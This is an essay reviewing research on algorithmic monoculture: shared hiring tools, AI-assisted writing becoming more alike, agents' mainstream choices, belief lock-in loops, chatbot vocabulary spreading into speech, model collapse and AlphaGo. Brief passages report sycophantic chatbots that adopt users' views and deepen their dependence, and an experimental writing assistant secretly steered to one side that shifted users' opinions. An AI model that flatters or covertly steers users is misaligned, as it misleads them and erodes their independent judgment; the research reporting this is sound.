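When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The usual fear is that one unexpected shock will hit them all at once, as one disease can destroy a whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

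In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a program that both firms can use. The program is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Their theorem needs two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on a list must on average be better than the second name on that list. The other is that the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first is less accurate. If both conditions hold, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm gains by using the program, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both used recruiters.

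Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for recruiters and about 2.19 for the program, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the program 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

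| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The program | 63.9 | 61.9 |

The program is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 61.9 each, less than the 62.1 each would have got if both had kept their recruiters. Firms that use the same ranking also share its mistakes. The program ranks the best candidate last 12.6 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With two independent recruiters, neither firm hires her 11.6 per cent of the time.

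The loss in this example is tiny, and it occurs only if the program is just slightly better than the recruiters. A program that put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time would leave both firms better off. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. One is about 4 per cent, and in another example, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard ranking model, sharing a program makes no difference.

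Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and tools. They proved that firms choosing for themselves always get at least half of the best achievable total, as long as no hire has negative value and every tool is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. They find this reassuring, although firms could still lose up to half of that total. The guarantee weakens if tools are systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is large enough. A program that reliably ranks unfamiliar candidates below weaker, familiar ones would be biased in this way, so the guarantee is weakest for tools that favour what people already accept.

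### How large the effect is in experiments

Similarly, AI help may improve each writer's story while making the stories less varied as a group. The best-known test is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser with 293 writers, some of whom could get plot ideas from a language model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that readers rated the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but that those stories were significantly more similar to one another.

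Later experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that AI use made people's work more similar by 0.33 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece is more similar to the others in its group than about 63 per cent of unassisted pieces are to the others in theirs. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain the effect.

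Another meta-analysis, of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, put the loss of variety at 0.86 standard deviations, which raises the 63 per cent to about 80. It also found that people working with AI produced more creative work than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. The 28 studies covered several questions, so some may not have measured variety. The two meta-analyses' estimates of lost variety are too far apart for either to be a safe guide to what will happen in a particular office or classroom. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when the task limited the possible meanings than when people could answer almost anything.

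When AI makes people's writing more similar, it may also reinforce the norms of a culture other than the writer's own. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* cites an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI autocomplete made Indian and American writers' work more alike by drawing it towards Western styles.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is broader but harder to interpret. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) reviewed research on language and cognition and warned that language models could standardise writing and reasoning. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, summarises a field study by Sourati's group, which found that writing style had become less varied across social media, news and scientific text since ChatGPT's release. This before-and-after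 comparison cannot exclude other causes, and people may still express as many ideas as before in a narrower range of styles.

### How AI ideas can add variety

The main exception is one of the largest experiments, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), in which 844 volunteers suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Each person first read and ranked some examples. In the control groups, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants in the same group. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples. Each new idea then became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20.

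The all-human chains grew more alike over time. Chains with many AI examples did not, and their ideas were more varied overall. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison favours the AI chains, their advantage in variety was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labelled and 0.26 when they were not. Including only a few AI examples had little or no effect. Creativity scores did not change in any group, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concluded that AI made the ideas different but no better.

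This result conflicts with the story experiment less than it appears to, because the two studies used different comparison groups. The unaided story writers had only their own ideas, while the unaided people in Ashkinaze's chains read and imitated one another. AI ideas came from outside the group and interrupted the imitation. The chains are more realistic than the story experiment in one way, since most people outside laboratories see what their colleagues and rivals produce. They are less realistic in another, since participants could only read the AI's ideas and could not ask it to do the task for them.

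The proportion of people who use AI also matters. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this in a formula. If *x* is the share of people who use the AI, and we pick two pieces of work at random and ask how different they are, the average answer is

variety = (1 − *x*)² · H + *x*² · A + 2*x*(1 − *x*) · M

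where H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M is the average difference between one of each.

Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.4 and M is 0.7, so that AI-assisted pieces resemble each other but differ from what people write alone. Variety is 0.6 when nobody uses the AI and rises to 0.625 when a quarter of people do. It returns to 0.6 when half do and falls to 0.4 when everyone does. A school that tried this tool with a few pupils would see more varied essays, but giving it to the whole class would make the essays much less varied.

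To estimate the real values, Nguyen and colleagues collected answers to eight tasks, such as explaining why stars might be vanishing one by one. They then mixed assisted and unassisted answers in different proportions to imitate rising adoption. When all the assistance came from a single model, variety generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest when they assumed people copied the model's answer unchanged. When people took only ideas from the model and wrote the answers themselves, stories at full adoption were slightly less varied than those people wrote without AI, but hypotheses were more varied.

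Variety also held up better in most settings when the AI used five different models and a range of personas, or characters for a model to play. Several of the curves then peaked at partial adoption, as in the invented example. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found a similar result. When the story plots came from ten AI personas, the writers' stories were about as varied as unaided ones. So part of the loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same tool in the same way, which a developer can change. Individual users have less reason to ask for this change, since each already gets a good story.

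### Which parts people leave to the model

A random seed is a number that starts a program's random-number generator, so that someone else can repeat the run and get the same result. Almost any number will work, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch examined programs submitted to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42 per cent of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026 the figure was 91.9 per cent.

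The choice of seed is an unusually clear example of an existing convention growing stronger as learning systems spread. But it usually matters little, so Burtch also tested whether anything more important had converged. The study compared 61,565 programs from 285 contests in two ways. One measure counted shared sequences of code, which reflect how a program is written. The other used embeddings designed to reflect what a program does and how it approaches the problem.

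The code became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the approaches showed no clear change. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts converged most, while calls to machine-learning methods did not converge. Burtch attributes this difference to competitors telling the AI which method to use and leaving the routine details to it.

This is good evidence for a difference between form and strategy, but weaker evidence that strategies have not narrowed at all. The margin of error for the average distance between approaches includes a decline as fast as the one in written code. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions a contest's programs cover, gives stronger evidence that strategies have not narrowed. However, contests with more AI-sounding comments in the code also had somewhat more similar approaches, although the link was about half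 as strong as for the written code.

The two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* found almost the reverse pattern for stories. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with a chatbot. The AI-assisted stories used wording about as varied as the unaided ones, but they were more alike on most embedding measures. This fits Burtch's explanation if the story writers left different parts of the work to the model than the Kaggle competitors did. Nine in ten of the writers with the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft. They seem to have rewritten its sentences and kept more of its structure, whereas the Kaggle competitors chose the structure themselves and accepted the model's sentences.

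Editing removed much of the similarity. Many of the chatbot's first drafts opened with someone waking up, and the drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to each other on the embedding measures than the finished texts. An experiment in which people could only accept or reject suggestions would not detect this effect.

Rewards also affected variety in the second experiment, in which 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could earn a bonus for standing out from the other participants, and the rest could earn one for meeting a quality standard. Among people who had the chatbot, the reward for originality increased variety on six of seven embedding measures. The share of text copied from the chatbot in the typical pitch was 67 per cent with that reward and 87 per cent with the reward for quality. The originality reward had no clear effect in the smaller story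 experiment. In both experiments, AI users offered that reward still produced less varied work than people writing alone.

Many earlier studies paid people just to finish, so they may overstate how much AI increases similarity among people who badly want to be noticed, such as applicants to a competitive university. But plenty of ordinary writing, such as an email about parking, brings no reward for originality. Experience with AI may not reduce the similarity, because participants who had used AI more tended to copy more of its text.

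*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written entirely by people with stories written entirely by GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by then. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For the human stories, different people did the steps. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human stories. But the human stories were far more varied, with an average distance of 0.53 between stories on the same prompt, against 0.19 for the AI stories.

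In the remaining chains, people did one kind of job and the model did the rest.

| Job that people did | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Having people review the stories did little for variety, because the model mostly didn't follow their advice. Human drafts varied widely at first but lost much of that variety when the model reworked them. Variety from human plans survived the model's reworking better. Stories were most varied when people revised them, partly because no model edited the text afterward. But revisers worked on each story twice and planners only once, so planning seems to be a more efficient use of people's time. The average creativity rating was lowest when people revised, at 4.54, although the differences among the four arrangements were not statistically reliable.

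The planning result agrees with the one from Kaggle. A model that handles the execution does less to make work conventional when people decide what the work will be. Human editors can evidently also bring a text back towards what people expect without AI. The all-human stories lost variety as people revised one another's work, with the average distance falling by 0.11 between the first draft and the last. One reviser turned an off-prompt draft about a young man asleep on a bench into a story about an AI waking up.

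### Letting the program choose

People increasingly ask AI agents to choose for them, which removes the step where they could have edited or refused a suggestion. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared such choices with people's own. In one study, they used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users and repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages that the same person already followed. A generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, favoured the more popular page. A personalised agent favoured it less, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics. All these effects were small, about a third of a standard deviation or less.

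In the other study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and agents picked from the same lists. The generic agent's selections were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own, but slightly more varied within each selection. The personalised agent, which had a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT, chose less popular items than the person did. Its picks were as evenly spread across genres as the person's own, but slightly less varied in content.

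An agent can make people more like each other or make each person more like their own past, depending on the information it has. A remedy for one kind of narrowing may worsen the other. Spotify's personal podcast recommendations had much the same effect as the personalised agent.

Matz and colleagues also varied the order of the lists. Some people saw a random order, some an order chosen by a generic model, and some an order chosen by a model that had information about them. The order made almost no difference to what they picked. This is fairly strong evidence that AI has much less influence when it orders the options than when it makes the choice, at least when people can see all 150 options. The study did not test intermediate cases, such as a chatbot that names three films.

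The news coverage went further than the data. CBS News reported in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that the research suggests AI could make people dull. But the agents' selections had no effect on anyone's life, and the researchers did not check whether anyone's taste changed. On the other hand, the main figures may understate the effect of regular use. The agents in the main comparison chose all their items at once, and their choices became more conventional and less varied when they chose one item at a time, as people will often have them do for tonight's film or tomorrow's restaurant.

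### After people stop using it

The narrowing is more likely to reinforce itself if AI changes people's habits, so it matters whether their work stays similar after they stop using AI.

Few studies have tested whether people's work stays more similar after they lose access to AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite one, by Zhou and colleagues (2026), which found that it does. De Rooij and Biskjaer say only that the effect may persist. Mikeda cites a four-month study in which people who had relied on AI could not match a control group once they had to work without it, but that result concerned performance and brain activity, not similarity. Most of the other experiments lasted a single session. The evidence is therefore thin, but it points towards a lasting effect.

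The effect could also reach people who never use AI. In a USC Dornsife article, Sourati says that if many of the people around him wrote and thought in a certain way, "I would feel a pressure to align with them", because their way would seem more credible or acceptable. Norms usually spread this way. If non-users have started to imitate users' style, the experiments will understate the effect of AI, because they measure it by comparing the two groups.

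The number 42 may already be following this route. In early 2026 it appeared in more than 70 per cent of the seeded programs in a broad sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub. People learn from that code, and so do new models, whose training data will contain 42 more often than their predecessors' did. Burtch did not test whether this makes the next model more likely to suggest 42, and on Kaggle the number is already so common that its share can rise little further. A better test would follow a convention that programmers still disagree about through several generations of models.

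## Whether models and their users entrench each other's beliefs

Programmers and models do no harm by reinforcing each other's use of the number 42, but opinions about medicine, politics or religion could spread the same way. A model learns a view from its users and repeats it to them. They become more confident in it because the model seems to agree, and the next model learns from these more confident users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. This is the strongest form of self-reinforcing narrowing because it concerns what people believe as well as what they write.

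### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose many users tell a chatbot that a certain herb helps them sleep. The developer trains the next version on their conversations, and the users then read in its answers that the herb works. They treat this as independent confirmation, although it comes partly from their own reports. If the developer then treats their greater confidence as new evidence, both the users and the developer have counted the same reports twice.

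Qiu and colleagues model this mathematically as N participants, one AI and N − 1 human users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round they take new, slightly inaccurate measurements. The users don't talk to each other. They tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines their reports and announces the result.

Two numbers describe trust. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side as much as oneself, 0.1 means counting its confidence at a tenth, and 0 means ignoring it. A false belief sets in when

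(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side shows how confidence changes in one trip around the loop. If every user becomes one unit more confident, the AI adds up N − 1 reports and becomes (N − 1)λ₁ units more confident. Each user then gains (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units of confidence from the AI, although nobody has learned anything new.

If the product is 0.9, the extra unit comes back as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These returns add only nine units in total, so new measurements can still change people's minds. If the product is 1.1, the amount that comes back grows by 10% on every trip and passes 100 units after about 50 trips. Confidence then grows much faster than new measurements accumulate, and beliefs settle near where the early measurements happened to put them.

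With 100 users and one AI, N is 101. If each side gives the other's confidence a weight of 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs still converge on the truth there, but that any more trust on either side would prevent it. They call this condition for failure relatively weak, and it looks even easier to meet for a popular chatbot, since a million users with the same levels of trust would give a product of 10,000.

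### What the threshold assumes

That figure assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows, which seems unlikely. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI instead divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂ for any number of users. A false belief then sets in only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on subjects they know little about, but this is a much stronger condition than requiring trust of a tenth.

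A similar condition applies to a chatbot that adapts to a single person. N is then 2, so λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. A flattering chatbot might come close to meeting this condition, because it takes its view almost entirely from the user. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers also increased users' trust in the AI and their dependence on it.

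A "false belief" in the theorem's sense may also be very close to the truth, since the theorem shows only that beliefs have no chance of settling exactly on it. If 100 people's measurements are each typically off by 10, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 1. A group that stopped learning at that point would be too confident in its belief, but the belief would be nearly right.

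The danger is greater when early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction and better evidence arrives late. Qiu and colleagues give the example of geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, which is how it looks to everyone. A population that had locked in this belief before the telescope was invented might have been too confident to learn from telescope observations.

The mathematical model also leaves out ways of correcting the loop. People in it keep taking measurements, but nobody checks facts or discovers that the AI is repeating what users told it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking can counter lock-in, as can sources of AI ability that don't depend on human opinion. A model that learns from verified proofs, for example, has evidence that its users did not supply. Such corrections should help most with factual questions and much less with harmful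 moral beliefs, because no agreed test could show that those beliefs are wrong.

### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with opinions instead of numbers by having a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. A larger model scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

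On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Beliefs about Ginsburg started in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was at about 0.9.

The simulation reasonably illustrates how a group could converge, but it provides little evidence about whether real people would move to extremes. The instructions required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, state it in fewer than ten words and avoid calling the issue complex. They also described the authority as an expert. Because one language model simulated everyone, its biases could have moved all 100 people in the same direction even without a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues accept that the simulation is simplified and would like later versions to include new evidence that contradicts the authority.

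### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the trunk and specific ideas at the tips. Their main measure of variety is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. Two religious festivals might share a small branch, while a festival and a tax law would share only a very large one. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

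Qiu and colleagues predicted that variety in users' messages would fall over time. On value-laden concepts, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, a less capable model. On all concepts together, it fell for both. People may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects. They suggest that variety can rise as people learn to use a versatile tool in more ways.

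They also predicted that variety would fall faster each time a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. To test this, they fitted curves to the data from before and after each update and checked whether the slope changed abruptly on that date. Most other influences, such as users' growing familiarity with the tool, change gradually and should not cause an abrupt change in slope.

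On the main measure of variety, the trend turned downward at all three updates that could be tested. Other measures gave broadly the same result for two of the updates, but four of the six measures showed no clear fall for the last update to GPT-3.5-turbo.

A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between individuals, languages and dates. Variety was lower on all six measures after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure was not. The six measures also overlap heavily, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

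The abrupt changes fit the lock-in hypothesis but could have other causes. A new version may answer differently, refuse different requests or attract different users, regardless of its training data. If it declined more political questions, for example, people might stop asking them. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, because someone who uses it only for Bible study may still have many political opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops."

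### How a slight bias can grow

Laboratory experiments provide much better evidence that a bias can pass from people to a machine and back. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

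The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on answers that were random except that 53 in every 100 were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because no other strategy would match more of the answers. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small bias added, it copied the bias without increasing it. This suggests models will exaggerate people's leanings most on questions where people's judgments are least consistent.

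Next, 50 new people did the task with the network. They gave their own answer to each set of faces before seeing the network's answer, so they could not copy it. They answered "more sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61 per cent in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead, and its bias did not grow.

Part of the network's influence came from the "AI" label. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the network was another person, they still picked up its bias but reached only 55 per cent. People who saw human answers labelled "AI" also reached about 55 per cent.

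The same thing happened with a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men, although men of all races hold about 44 per cent of such jobs in the United States. After looking at these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

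The influence can also be good. In a task where people judged the direction of moving dots, those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. The improvement was about as large as the bias people learned from a biased algorithm, though they were less aware of the biased algorithm's influence.

Glickman and Sharot studied only one round of the feedback loop, because they did not retrain the network on the later participants' answers. They also did not test whether the bias lasted. It might well have faded, since people doing the face task alone started with a bias towards "more sad" and mostly lost it with practice.

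### Writing assistants that take sides

People's opinions on public issues might be harder to change than their first impressions of some faces, which they have little reason to defend. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favor one side.

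*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found that attitudes moved towards the AI's position in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which people may have firmer views than on social media.

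This is good evidence that an assistant can change the opinions people express soon after using it. But the researchers chose the assistant's opinions, so the experiments did not test whether a model that had learned its opinions from users would have the same effect.

When Jakesch and colleagues first built their assistant, it tended to switch sides if the writer argued strongly for the opposite view. They had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep it on its assigned side. An ordinary assistant, without such instructions, may mostly help people argue for what they already think. That could entrench everyone's opinions without making them more alike, since supporters and critics of social media would each get help with their own case.

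### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Vocabulary is easier to track across a whole population than opinion is, because chatbots greatly overuse certain words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a version of GPT-4.1 complete 100,000 English news sentences. The word "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of its completions but only 16 of the originals. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

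Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, their frequency in news writing rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, falling by about 30 per cent in Persian and Japanese. Juzek calls the findings correlational because the mix of news sources may have changed. Some of these words were also rising slightly before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots may have sped up an existing trend.

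News writing is also limited evidence of changed habits because a journalist may have pasted in a chatbot's words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore examines unscripted conversation in science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after ChatGPT's release and six became less common. The average rise was about 23 per cent, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed.

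Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did the largest study of this kind, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and later extended it to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled spontaneous. To estimate how the use of each word ChatGPT favours would have changed without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

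An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused the change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent had noticed anything about its choice of words.

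People absorb language from models without realising it, but picking up a word like "delve" is not the same as adopting an opinion. Their vocabulary may not have narrowed either. Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, which suggests that people were adding words more than giving them up.

The change also partly reversed. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than expected. People can evidently resist a model's influence when they recognise it, but a slight shift in opinion is much harder to notice than an odd word.

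### When models learn from other models' text

Models can also lose variety by learning from each other's text. In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that the rarest parts of the original data disappear when developers train models indiscriminately on text from earlier models (described in Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026, *Technohybridism*). Researchers call this model collapse.

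Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual belief, and a model that reproduces these proportions faithfully writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them expresses the belief. If each later model learns only from the 1,000 texts written by the one before it, a belief that disappears cannot return. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 per cent.

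The main reply, also from 2024, comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, Gerstgrasser's team found that developers can avoid collapse by adding model-written text to the human data instead of replacing it. In the example, the original 1,000 texts would stay in the collection, so the unusual belief could never vanish from it. Its share would vary at first and then settle, much like the share of a colour in the Pólya urn. Total collapse is unlikely in practice because developers have no obvious reason to throw away their human text.

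Yakura and colleagues found that people have started to talk like models, so new human text is not a fully independent check on models. But the change they found is slight and limited to a small set of words, so their objection that human language no longer provides an independent check is overstated. Text written before ChatGPT's release is unaffected, but it contains no information about later ideas or changes in opinion.

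A more immediate problem is that developers often cannot tell which recent text people wrote themselves. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also point out that people can spread a model's phrases among themselves even if no developer retrains a model on those phrases. Keeping the original human data would not prevent that spread.

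### Whether anyone has observed the whole loop

No published study has followed a belief from users into a model, back to users and into later models, and shown it growing stronger each time. Researchers have good experimental evidence that a model can exaggerate a bias in human data, and that people can pick up biases, opinions and words from a model. The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which beliefs that a model has changed shape its successor. The WildChat analysis is relevant to this step, but it could not show what each new model version had learned from users.

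Glickman and Sharot came closest to observing the loop in a laboratory. The bias was 3 percentage points in the first group and 11 points in the last group by the end of the experiment. If every trip around the loop multiplied a bias this much, nearly everyone would soon give the same answer. But the participants could consult only the faces and the network, whereas people forming an opinion on the death penalty can also talk to friends, read the news and remember what they used to think.

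The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the word "delve", which passed from human writing into ChatGPT and from ChatGPT into people's speech. Yakura and colleagues found that newer GPT models used it less often than people do when editing text, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would have increased its use. The overuse was easy to correct because the public found it annoying and OpenAI lost nothing by removing it. Both would put up less resistance to a belief that users like to hear.

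## What learning systems have done to the search for new solutions

The rules of a board game determine who wins, regardless of anyone's preferences, so a system that learns by winning can discover that experts are wrong. The best-documented case is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. People had studied the game for centuries when AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

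### How AlphaGo found a move that people overlooked

AlphaGo began by copying people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more probable. A second network learned from games of this kind to estimate who would win from a given position.

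During a match, AlphaGo explored many continuations before each move. In simplified form, it looked next at whichever move had the highest

score = average result so far + *c* · P · √N / (1 + *n*)

Here P is the probability that the network trained on human games gives to the move, N is the number of continuations examined so far, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a fixed weight. An unlikely move starts with a tiny bonus, but the bonus grows as long as the program keeps examining other moves instead.

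Suppose a loss counts as −1, a win as +1 and an untried move as 0, and *c* is 5. Suppose also that a familiar move with a P of 0.5 has averaged 0.10. The program will then first try a move with a P of 1 in 10,000 after about 50,000 continuations. If the result is good, the move's average rises and the program returns to it.

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where convention advised against it, and some commentators took it for a mistake. The program estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but played it because its search and its experience of self-play favoured it. People can find such moves too. AlphaGo gave similar odds to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

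In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the next version, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules and no human games. It learned by playing itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some of them for its own. A comparison network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning. The human record was therefore partly right and a useful place to start, but learning only from it limited how well a program played.

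### What professional players did next

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move by using KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

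They also looked for the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the record. If some earlier game has the same first nine moves but none has the same first ten, the departure comes at move 10. The sooner a game departs, the more novel it is considered. Novelty by this measure tends to fall over time because a growing record leaves fewer untried openings, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

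The new moves also improved. Before AI overtook people, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier recorded games scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves gained 0.60 points and new moves gained 1.11, which cut the gap to 0.09. Departing from tradition was therefore almost no handicap, although new moves were still no better than others on average.

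Memorising the program's choices can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved in much the same way. Moves after the twentieth also improved, although by then 99 per cent of games had reached sequences that nobody had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just strayed from the program's line. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in training could have contributed.

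Novelty can rise even as players become more alike, since they could all abandon the old openings for the same new ones. There are signs that they did. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, found that players' first 50 moves matched AI's choices far more often after 2016. The increase was much smaller later in the game, where imitation is harder.

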